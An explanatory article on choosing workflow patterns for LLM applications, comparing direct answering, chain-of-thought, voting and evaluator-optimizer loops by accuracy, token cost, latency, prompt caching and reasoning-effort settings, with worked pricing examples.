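# Choosing a workflow pattern for LLM agents: direct answering, chain-of-thought, voting and evaluator-optimizer loops

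## What a workflow pattern is and the patterns in common use

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Software built on one can answer a question with a single request to the model, or it can combine several requests in a workflow pattern, which is a fixed arrangement, written into the code, that turns a query into an answer. The model might reason about the question in one request and write up the answer in the next. It might attempt the same question in several requests so that the code can take a vote. In another common pattern, the model drafts an answer in one request and criticises it in another, and the code repeats the process until the draft passes. Developers use these patterns in customer support, programming tools and document analysis. All of them use more tokens or time than a single request, and none raises accuracy on every task, so a developer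 has to decide whether a given task is worth the extra tokens or time.

### Calls, tokens and tools

A call is one request to a language model and the text the model generates in reply. The first example in Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* sends the greeting "Hello, Claude" and gets back "Hello!". The usage record attached to the reply lists 12 input tokens and 6 output tokens. Tokens are the units in which models process text and companies charge for it. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, per token; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters for Claude. The two-word greeting probably came to 12 tokens because the formatting around a message counts too.

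Anthropic's API keeps nothing between requests, so when one step of a workflow needs an earlier step's output, the code has to send that text again as input. Anthropic also warns that identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting that makes generation least random. This variation makes software harder to test, but voting depends on it, because asking the same question five times would be pointless if the answers always matched.

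A single call may also use more computation than its visible answer suggests. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI bills those hidden tokens as output. Anthropic turns this kind of thinking on by default for the Claude 5 models. The number of calls is therefore only a rough measure of how much computation a pattern uses.

A tool is an operation that the application offers to the model, such as a calculator, a database query or a web search. In the usual sequence, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model replies with a structured request that gives the tool's name and arguments. The application's code runs the operation and sends a new request containing the conversation so far and the result. The model then continues, perhaps by requesting another tool. Each use adds at least one round trip. Web search and a few other tools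 run on Anthropic's servers instead, where several searches can happen within one request from the application.

### Workflows and agents

The word "agent" had no settled meaning when these patterns got their names. In December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison complained that people used it in many senses while assuming that everyone else shared theirs. He was writing in a short commentary that recommended an Anthropic article from the same month and shared its title, *Building effective agents*. In the Anthropic article, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang define a workflow as a system in which models and tools follow paths that a developer has laid down in code. They use "agent" for a system in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools.

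The code for a workflow contains the steps (send this, take the reply, send that), so a developer could diagram them before any query arrives. The code for an agent is mostly a loop that runs whatever tool the model calls, returns the result and repeats until the model stops calling tools or the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and reserve agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. They also warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound, since later steps build on earlier mistakes.

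### Nine patterns and their call counts

In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) train a small network to pick a workflow pattern for each query from a fixed menu of nine. They record how many model calls each pattern takes.

| Group | Pattern | What goes in | Who decides the next step | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | The query | Nobody; there is one step | 1 |
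| Sequential | Reason, then answer | The query, then the written reasoning | Code | 2 |
| Sequential | Reason, verify, answer | The query, then the reasoning, then the reasoning with a critique | Code | 3 |
| Sequential | Routing | The query, to a router and then to one of two specialised reasoners | The router call, among branches fixed in code | 3 |
| Parallel | Sectioning | A separate part of the task to each call, then the partial results | Code | 4 |
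| Parallel | Voting | The same query for every attempt | Code | 4 |
| Parallel | Orchestrator-workers | The query to the orchestrator, a subtask to each worker | The orchestrator call, which sets the subtasks | 4 |
| Iterative | Evaluator-optimizer | The query, then the draft and the feedback on it | The evaluator call, up to a limit set in code | 4–7 |
| Iterative | Autonomous agent | The query, then the result of each tool use | The model | 4 |

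The four groups come from Taparia and colleagues, who give one example of each: the single call, chain-of-thought (reasoning written out before the answer), voting and the evaluator-optimizer loop. The other five patterns can be grouped by their shape, though not all of them fit neatly. Routing is sequential in that one call follows another, but its main purpose is to choose a branch. Orchestrator-workers is parallel only if the workers run at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), they run one after another unless the developer arranges otherwise, so by default the many calls add cost without producing an answer any sooner.

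Eight of the nine patterns make a fixed number of calls, whatever the query. For example, direct answering makes one call and reason-then-answer makes two. The number varies only for the evaluator-optimizer loop, which runs until the answer converges or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds.

These counts come from one implementation and may not hold for others. A developer can take three samples for a vote, or forty, instead of four. The direct pattern counts as one call even though Taparia and colleagues let it use tools, so the figures seem to exclude tool round trips. Sectioning and orchestrator-workers are also less distinct here than in their definitions. Schluntz and Zhang separate them by whether the developer fixes the parts of the task in advance or a model sets them for each input. A developer can fix little in advance for a benchmark of unrelated questions, and both patterns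 use four calls.

The autonomous agent entry is the most likely to mislead, because four calls is a very short run for a system that Schluntz and Zhang say may operate for many turns. Its results are not a fair test of the long-running coding agents of 2026. Taparia and colleagues also used small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A model that reasons by default already does in one direct call much of what reason-then-answer does in two.

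### One refund question, handled four ways

Suppose a customer writes to a shop on 17 April to ask whether they can still return a kettle that they ordered on 14 March and received on 19 March. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, so the deadline is 18 April and the answer is yes. Someone who counted from the order date would get a deadline of 13 April and wrongly refuse the return.

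**Direct.** One call receives the message and the shop's policy and writes the reply. If it counts from the wrong date, there is no later step to catch the mistake.

In a **sequential** workflow, one call writes out the reasoning, for example that the policy counts from delivery, delivery was on 19 March, and thirty days later is 18 April. The next call turns that reasoning into a reply to the customer. A verifying call between them can check which date the reasoning used.

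In a **parallel** workflow, the code makes several calls at once. Voting puts the same question to each call and returns the majority verdict, which helps if the model picks the wrong date occasionally but not if it does so nearly every time. Sectioning would give the dates to one call and the rules on used kitchen goods to another, then merge the two findings.

In an **iterative** workflow, one call drafts the reply and another compares it with the policy text. If the draft counts the deadline from the order date, the evaluator flags the error and the drafting call runs again with that feedback. An autonomous agent would instead look up the order with a tool, work out the deadline with a calculator, and reply once the model judged that it had enough information.

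A few lines of ordinary code should do the date arithmetic in any of the four patterns. The model still has to choose the right date to count from, and the patterns differ in how many chances they give it to get that right.

### The 2024 catalogue and its later names

Taparia and colleagues credit their patterns to *Building effective agents*. In it, Schluntz and Zhang start from the augmented LLM, a model equipped with retrieval, tools and memory, and build up through five workflows to the agent. Their simplest workflow is prompt chaining, where each call works on the previous call's output and code can check the intermediate result before passing it on. The two reasoning patterns in the table are special cases of prompt chaining.

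Anthropic specified when each workflow is suitable. Chaining suits a task that splits cleanly into fixed steps, such as writing an outline, checking it and then writing the document. Routing needs distinct categories, such as refund requests, general questions and technical support, and a classifier that can tell them apart. Sectioning can be as simple as one call answering a user while another screens the message for inappropriate content. Schluntz and Zhang use "voting" to mean more than a majority count. For example, a model might review a piece of code for security holes under several different prompts, and the developer can set the number of votes needed to raise an alarm to balance false alarms against missed problems.

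Orchestrator-workers is for tasks whose parts nobody can predict, such as a change to a program that may affect two files or twenty. Schluntz and Zhang look for two signs that a task suits the evaluator-optimizer loop: a person's feedback demonstrably improves the model's output, and the model can give that kind of feedback itself. The second is harder to establish, and much of the later research on these loops concerns whether models can do this.

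In April 2026 Anthropic renamed the evaluator-optimizer loop "generator-verifier" and orchestrator-workers "orchestrator-subagent", and added three arrangements for longer-lived agents that share a task queue, a message channel or a store of findings. In June, Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gave a different list, which calls routing "classify-and-act" and adds to the older patterns a tournament, in which a judging call compares rival attempts in pairs.

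The June article also describes a case that the 2024 definitions did not foresee, in which the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can now write a workflow for the task at hand as a script that a separate program executes. Anthropic explains that in ordinary agent work the model usually decides what to do turn by turn, whereas here the plan is in the script, with its loops, branches and intermediate results. Code therefore sets the path, as in a workflow, but the model writes that code, as an agent might. Anthropic cautions that these dynamic workflows often use more tokens and suit complex, high-value tasks.

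The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) handles such cases better by classifying workflows according to when their structure becomes fixed. Static methods commit to a reusable template before deployment, while dynamic methods build, select or alter the structure for the current input or in response to what happens during the run. A five-way vote that a developer coded in advance is therefore static, and a script that Claude writes for the current task is dynamic, although both are code by the time they run. The survey also distinguishes the template from the graph of steps realised on a particular run and from the trace of what was executed. This distinction matters when estimating costs because an evaluator-optimizer loop has one template but may make four calls on one query and seven on the next.

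### Anthropic's advice on choosing

In 2024 Schluntz and Zhang told developers to find the simplest solution that works and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. They thought a single well-prepared call with retrieval and examples would be enough for many applications. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) turns this advice into an order of preference. Developers should first try the whole task with a single agent, with the steps written into its prompt. Only if the result is not good enough should they choose another pattern, based on how the agent fails.

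From there, the default is a sequential workflow, for work in which one step needs the output of another. Parallel calls are for independent subtasks when latency, the wait for an answer, is the bottleneck. The developer should decide beforehand how to combine contradictory results. Evaluation loops come last, and only where the developer can measure the improvement. They need a limit on rounds and a threshold for acceptable quality, because an evaluator can keep finding small faults long after quality has stopped rising. Where an ordinary program can do the checking, such as a linter for code style, Anthropic would use it instead of a model.

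This advice comes from Anthropic's work with "dozens of teams", not from an experiment. Anthropic gives no accuracy figures and no comparison with teams that chose differently. It says that separate calls for separate considerations often beat one call that handles them all, which may well be right, but it offers no measurement to support this. The recommended starting point also depends on the reader. A month later, Anthropic suggested that teams that had already decided to use several agents begin with orchestrator-subagent in most cases. The preference for simplicity deserves somewhat more trust than the rest, if only because Anthropic sells tokens and is telling its customers to try the cheaper option first.

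## What each pattern costs and how to tell whether it pays

A developer who wants to try the least demanding pattern first has to decide whether to count calls, tokens, money or time, because the ranking can change with the measure. Tokens measure computation better than calls do, but they don't all have the same price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens for each model in the current Claude range. Some charges are not for tokens, such as the one cent for a web search, which is added to the price of the tokens in its results.

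### One query, priced four ways

Suppose an input token costs 1 unit, an output token costs 5, and the prompt is 500 tokens long. A direct answer of 20 tokens costs 500 + 5 × 20 = 600 units. If the model writes 400 tokens of reasoning and answer in the same call, the cost rises to 2,500. A vote among five such answers costs 12,500.

The cost of an evaluator-optimizer loop is harder to calculate because the input to later calls includes the output of earlier ones. The draft costs 2,500 units, the same as the chain-of-thought answer. The evaluator reads the prompt and the draft (900 tokens) and writes 200 tokens of criticism, which costs 1,900 units. The revising call reads the prompt, the draft and the criticism (1,100 tokens) and writes 400 tokens, which costs 3,100. Evaluating the new draft costs another 1,900, for a total of 9,400.

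| Pattern | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in units | Output tokens the user waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1 | 500 | 20 | 600 | 20 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 500 | 400 | 2,500 | 400 |
| Vote of five | 5 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 12,500 | 400 |
| Draft, evaluate, revise, evaluate | 4 | 3,400 | 1,200 | 9,400 | 1,200 |

The loop uses slightly more tokens than the vote (4,600 against 4,500) but costs a quarter less, since fewer of them are output.

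The last column is a rough proxy for latency. Every call adds to the cost, but latency depends on the longest sequence of calls in which each must wait for the one before. If calls A and B run in parallel and call C needs both results, the developer pays for all three, but the user waits only for C and the slower of A and B. The five voting calls can run in parallel, so the vote takes about as long as one chain-of-thought answer, while the loop's four calls must run one after another.

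Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, point out that latency grows only modestly with the number of votes. It grows at least partly because the code has to wait for the slowest answer. They contrast voting with beam search, which extends several partial solutions step by step and keeps the most promising. In their tests on a small Qwen model, beam search was the most accurate method but used far more tokens and time than the others.

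Waiting for a busy server also adds latency. In *Aragog*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied workflows built on open models and found an average of 5.2 model calls per request. Those calls took 79.4% of the total time, and tools and framework code took the rest. The researchers note that a large model on an idle processor can answer sooner than a small, cheap one with a full queue. A developer can also pay more for speed, or less if the work can wait, without changing the pattern. Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that can wait, and double for a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly on some models.

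### Rereading and prompt caching

Resending earlier text with every request makes long conversations expensive. Suppose each of an agent's ten rounds adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The first request contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the tenth 10,000. The developer pays for 55,000 input tokens, although only 10,000 of them are new. Input costs rise roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

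Prompt caching removes most of this repetition. The provider stores the processed start of a prompt, and later requests that begin with exactly the same text can reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and rereading it costs 0.1 times that price on most models or 0.05 times on Claude Sonnet 5.5. At the Sonnet rate, input for the ten rounds would cost 14,750 units instead of 55,000. By default, the stored text expires five minutes after its last use.

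Some workflows need their prompts rearranged before one call can reuse text cached by another. A model's standing instructions come before the conversation in the prompt, so an evaluator with its own instructions cannot reuse what the drafting call cached. Developers can fix this by putting the shared material first and each role's instructions last.

Parallel calls have a different problem because stored text becomes available only once the first response has started. A vote of five on a 10,000-token document costs 60,000 units without caching and 24,500 with it if the code waits for the first response to start before sending the other four requests. If all five go out together, none can reuse text stored by another, and each may incur the surcharge for storing the document. Caching would not help with the 500-token prompt in the earlier example, because Anthropic's minimum on current models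 is 512 tokens.

Caching also leaves the price of output unchanged. In a sample bill from Anthropic, a coding session uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. Reading 40,000 of the input tokens from the cache cuts the input charge from $0.20 to just under $0.05, but the total falls only from $0.58 to $0.43. The proportional saving in time can be larger. When Anthropic launched the feature in 2024, it reported that caching a 100,000-token prompt cut the wait for the first token from 11.5 seconds to 2.4.

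### The price of one more correct answer

Whether a pattern is worth the extra computation depends on how much it improves accuracy. Suppose that, on some set of questions, direct answering is right 55% of the time, chain-of-thought 70% and voting 76%. These figures are invented, but the method works with measured ones.

Moving from direct answering to chain-of-thought uses 1,900 more units per query and yields 0.15 more correct answers per query, so each additional correct answer takes 1,900 / 0.15, or about 12,700 units. Moving from chain-of-thought to the vote uses another 10,000 units per query but yields only 0.06 more correct answers, or about 167,000 units for each. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price of $2 per million input tokens, each additional correct answer costs about 2.5 cents with chain-of-thought and 33 cents with the vote.

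A utility formula expresses the same trade-off for any number of patterns:

U = accuracy − λ × cost

The weight λ is the amount of accuracy a developer would give up to save one unit of cost. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the value of a correct answer in units of cost. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) applies this formula to direct answering and chain-of-thought because comparing accuracy alone ignores token use. Huang and colleagues also subtract a separately weighted penalty for latency.

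The best choice in the example depends on the value of a correct answer. The table gives the total value of 1,000 queries minus the cost of the calls at Sonnet 5.5 prices.

| Value of a correct answer | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | **$4.30** | $2.00 | −$17.40 |
| $0.10 | $53.80 | **$65.00** | $51.00 |
| $1.00 | $548.80 | $695.00 | **$735.00** |

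If a wrong answer does harm, the value of a correct one should include the harm avoided. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call this the price of error in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. In an example for medical diagnosis, they calculate about $333 per error from the average malpractice payout and the chance that a mistake leads to a lawsuit. At that price, the vote's extra two cents would pay for itself if it prevented one error in every 16,000 queries. The real price is probably higher, since their estimate leaves out harm to patients that doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

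Latency can change which model is worth using. On difficult mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models were worth their price once a mistake cost one cent (a caption in the same paper gives 20 cents). When they also charged $10 for every minute of waiting, that threshold rose to $10 per mistake.

Additional correct answers can also be expensive in practice. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) describes a system that picks a reasoning method for each query. Changing its settings from minimising cost to maximising accuracy raised accuracy from 85.8% to 89.4% and average output from 893 to 6,922 tokens. That is about 167,000 extra output tokens for each additional correct answer, or $1.67 at Sonnet 5.5 prices.

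λ has to match the unit in which the formula counts tokens. A λ chosen for single tokens is wrong by a factor of a thousand if the formula counts thousands of tokens. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, found a similar mistake in the scoring of a competition for industrial agents. One component ran from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect despite its nominal weight of 10%. Putting it on the same scale as the others would have swapped the top two teams.

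Dividing accuracy by cost ignores what an answer is worth, though it looks simpler than choosing a λ. In the example, direct answering gives the most correct answers per unit of cost, and it would still do so if each correct answer were worth a million dollars. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports a similar pattern with energy in place of money. A cap of 1,024 reasoning tokens gave the highest accuracy for every combination of model and benchmark, but never the most correct answers per joule. The ratio is useful to an operator with a fixed supply of energy and more questions than it can cover. A developer who has to answer every query needs to know the cost of the additional correct answers.

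### The Pareto frontier

A developer who cannot put a value on a correct answer can still rule out a pattern if another is at least as good on both accuracy and cost and strictly better on one of them. The remaining patterns make up the Pareto frontier. In the example, direct answering, chain-of-thought and the vote are all on the frontier because each is more accurate than the cheaper ones. The loop would drop out if it scored 69%, since chain-of-thought is cheaper and scores 70%. If the loop scored 77%, the developer could rule out the vote.

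Zellinger and Thomson point out that the frontier doesn't show whether to choose a cheap option that makes more mistakes or an expensive one that makes fewer. It can also include a pattern that is never the best choice. Suppose the loop scored 72%. No other single pattern would eliminate it, but a developer could send a random 69% of queries to the vote and the rest to chain-of-thought. This mixture would cost 9,400 units on average, the same as the loop, and get 74.1% right. The loop can be the best option, at any value of a correct answer, only if it scores above 74.1%.

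### Spending the same money another way

In a matched-budget comparison, every pattern has the same limit on tokens or money. The loop uses 9,400 units, so a fair comparison would be with a vote of three or four (7,500 or 10,000 units), not a single attempt. Limiting every pattern to the same number of steps does not match their budgets. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) set the same step limits for the workflows they compared, but token use still varied widely, and using more tokens did not guarantee higher accuracy.

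The same budget could also go to a stronger model. A vote of five with Sonnet 5.5 costs 2.5 cents at list prices. One chain-of-thought call to Claude Fable 5.2, which costs four times as much per token, would cost 2 cents if it wrote as much as one Sonnet call. The developer could also spend the 2.5 cents on a single Sonnet call with a higher reasoning setting, which would cover 2,400 output tokens instead of 400, although the user would wait longer. A vote of five with Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about an eighth of a cent, almost the same as one direct answer from Sonnet. A test that compares the vote only with a single call to the same model leaves out these options.

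The choice of baseline can also make a pattern look better than it is. Compared with direct answering, the vote in the example gains 21 points and uses about 57,000 units per additional correct answer. But 15 of those points come from the written reasoning, which without a vote uses a fifth of the units. Voting itself adds six points, at 167,000 units per additional correct answer.

A limit on output length can weaken a baseline less visibly. Suppose the limit cuts off one in ten chain-of-thought answers before the model reaches a conclusion, and the benchmark marks those answers wrong. If they would have been as accurate as the rest, the baseline falls from 70% to 63%. A vote run under a looser limit would then seem to gain 13 points instead of six, and the number of units apparently needed for each additional correct answer would fall to about 77,000. An effect of this kind appears in *Characterization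 of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, where raising the cap from 64 to 256 reasoning tokens substantially improved one model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

Small tests are risky for a similar reason. On a hundred questions, chance alone can easily produce a three-point difference, and if the vote's true gain is three points rather than six, each additional correct answer requires 333,000 units.

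### Falling prices

The break-even points also depend on the price of tokens. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

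If every price fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, the vote would start to pay when a correct answer was worth 2.6 cents instead of 33. However, a developer who stays with the same model sees little of this decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. The price per token at a constant level of capability fell by about 40% a year, entirely because more capable models were released. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the decline at constant capability at about 70% a year and also attributes it to new models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to ten-fold a year.

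These estimates differ partly because Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, while Zhu measures token prices across the whole range of models on sale. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but had task data for only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier behind the 13-fold estimate, too few to test for one. Roodman's figure is probably the better guide for a developer willing to switch to the cheapest model for the task.

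Switching models changes accuracy as well as price. A newer model that gets most of the questions right in one call leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct. If its price were a thirteenth of the old model's but the vote's gain shrank from six points to one, the break-even value would fall from 33 cents to only about 15 cents.

A developer can also wait for a better model instead of adding calls. The vote in the example reaches 76% and costs five times as much as one chain-of-thought answer. If the cost of a given score falls 13-fold a year, then in about seven and a half months a single call to a new model should reach 76% for what one chain-of-thought answer costs today. If the cost falls by Zhu's figure of 40% a year, it would take a little over three years.

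## Answering directly or reasoning step by step first

The smallest addition to a direct answer is to have the model write out its reasoning in the same call. In the priced example, this raised the cost of a query from 600 units to 2,500. Developers used to ask for reasoning in the prompt, with a line such as "think step by step". Many current models reason before they answer without being asked, so developers now often choose how much reasoning to allow.

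### Why written reasoning can help

A language model produces one token at a time, and it runs the text so far through the same number of layers for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. If the model writes 400 tokens of reasoning before its answer, it makes 400 more passes through those layers, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes.

Suppose a delivery contains 17 boxes of 24 candles, 39 candles are broken, and the query asks how many are usable. To answer directly, the model has to write "369" with no intermediate results to read. The multiplication, the carrying and the subtraction must all happen inside the layers. With reasoning, the model might write:

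- 17 × 20 = 340
- 17 × 4 = 68
- 340 + 68 = 408
- 408 − 39 = 369

Each line needs one small operation on numbers already in the text. Mistakes stay in the text too, so if the second line gave 58 instead of 68, the model could do everything else correctly and still answer 359.

Mathematical results cited in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also show that writing out steps extends what a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do.

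### One call or two

The model can write its reasoning and its answer in a single call, and code can extract the answer from the end of the output. The reason-then-answer pattern splits this into two calls, and the second takes the first call's reasoning as input. If 380 of the 400 output tokens in the priced example are reasoning, the first call costs 2,400 units and the second 980. The total of 3,380 units is about a third more than the single call costs, although the model does hardly any extra work on the problem.

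The extra third gives the developer a point where code can log the reasoning, reject it, or send it to a cheaper model that writes the answer in a strict format.

When the first call uses a reasoning model, the second call may not receive the reasoning. OpenAI hides the reasoning text and returns only an opaque record, which a later call can use if the application passes it back and the model belongs to the same family. A call to any other model receives only the visible output, so if it needs an explanation, the first prompt has to include a request for a written one.

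### Where the gains were in 2024

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences to find which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. They found 110 papers with a total of 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answering. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

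Their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets, showed the same pattern. Gains from step-by-step reasoning reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 41.6 on the harder MATH benchmark. Commonsense questions and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. Scores also rose on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, but as much as 95% of that gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

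To find out why, they separated planning from execution. The model first turned each problem into a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical formulas for logic puzzles. They then compared three ways of getting an answer from the plan: the model answered directly, the model worked through the plan step by step, or an external program ran it. On many of the datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the improvement. Working through the steps mattered more, but the external program did this better than the model in most settings. For the candle query, a developer would therefore do well to have the model write 17 × 24 − 39 and let ordinary code evaluate it.

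Sprague and colleagues did not give direct answering and chain-of-thought equal compute, and they acknowledge that a fair test would do so, for example by combining direct answers to several prompts. This makes chain-of-thought's 0.7-point gain outside mathematics and logic look even less worth the extra compute.

### Models that reason when told not to

The gain from reasoning is measured against direct answers, so it is less meaningful when models reason despite being asked to answer directly, as many do. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens, and about 63% of those contained a step of reasoning.

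The researchers also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the reply themselves and stopping the model within 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought beat these forced answers by 16.0 points for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. The gain was only 2.7 points over the answers Qwen4-Max gave when it was simply asked to answer directly. It had replied at length to 79% of the requests for a bare answer, so most of its "direct" answers already included reasoning.

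Ariel and colleagues estimate one gain from the other with a simple formula, in which w is the share of long replies:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. A developer who asks for a short answer will gain little by adding a reasoning instruction, but already pays for reasoning tokens in four replies out of five, while one who caps the reply at a few tokens loses roughly the full 16 points. The formula failed on HotpotQA, where answers are often long names and reply length is a poor indicator of reasoning.

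Stricter instructions suppress some of the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin et al., 2026) tested them on five models whose thinking mode was already off. On open-ended questions, the share of replies containing only an answer rose from near zero to roughly 40%, while accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable.

### From a prompt to a trained habit

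*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces how reasoning moved from the prompt into training. Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022. That year, the developers of Galactica, a model for scientific text, also gave it a marked section of the output for intermediate reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which was designed to think for longer before responding. DeepSeek then released the R1 family, whose training rewarded answers that put the thinking in a separate section.

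Training a model to think before responding can help even when prompting for it does not. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave worse chat responses when prompted to plan first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to think before responding comfortably outperformed it.

Asking a model to reason step by step adds almost nothing if it already does so by itself. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared prompts on multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 4.4 points for eight models that ran without a reasoning mode. For four models with reasoning enabled, the effect was at most half a point and indistinguishable from chance. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) still uses the instruction, following official guidelines for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ that recommend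 it for mathematics. The guidelines also recommend asking for the final answer in a box, which helps code find it.

Turning reasoning on made a bigger difference than any of the prompts, adding 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 then added only 0.5 to 2.1 points and used another 342 to 788 tokens per question. That is about 16,000 to 164,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer, depending on how those figures are paired.

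### Effort settings

Developers now control reasoning mainly through a setting, which OpenAI and Anthropic call effort and Google calls the thinking level. In several of the newest models, developers can't turn reasoning off.

| Company | Lowest and highest levels | Can reasoning be switched off? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "none" to "max", depending on the model | Yes on GPT-6.1 Terra; no on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra |
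| Anthropic | "low" to "max" | Yes on Claude Sonnet 5, and on Claude Opus 5 up to "high" effort; no on Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | "minimal" or "low" to "high" | The levels for recent Gemini 3 models do not include "none" |

Even at a given effort level, Claude judges for each request whether to think and for how long, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*. It may answer a simple factual question without thinking. Developers cannot disable thinking on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but they can influence its depth with the effort setting. Prompts give them less control. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

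Changing the effort setting in the middle of a conversation can undo the savings from prompt caching. In an example from Anthropic, switching from medium to low effort made the next request store 3,546 tokens again instead of rereading them at a discount. Reasoning also counts towards any limit on output. OpenAI warns that a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible text, in which case the developer pays for reasoning and gets no answer. The company recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first.

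Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that an agent's effort level affects how much it reasons, and also how many files it reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking in with the user.

### What more effort buys

Adding even a little reasoning can greatly improve accuracy. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements that placed one item in front of or behind another. Raising reasoning effort from none to low increased accuracy by 20.6 points. At a chain-length setting of 1,024, the model was less consistent with low effort but still nearly perfect with medium and high effort.

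More reasoning effort helps little if the model lacks the information it needs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether models can find the right visual evidence in an image. Raising GPT-5.5 from no effort to "xhigh" increased its accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or about seven more correct answers out of 85, but the cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold. Raising Claude Fable 5's effort multiplied its cost by 31 without improving its accuracy.

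More reasoning effort can raise one model's score and lower another's on the same questions. *CaveBench* (2026) tests models on how physical apparatus shown in images works. Between low and high effort, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Results for individual devices varied more. Sol rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on another device, but each of these figures comes from only ten trials.

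An average can also hide tasks that a model solves at low effort and fails at high effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different effort settings. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at "xhigh" that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved at "high". Each task ran once per setting, so chance may explain these reversals, and a four-run check found them about as often as chance would predict. The evidence on cost is firmer, with the highest setting costing up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that a model solved at every level.

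### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built questions that models answer less accurately the longer they reason. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In its written reasoning, it found the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

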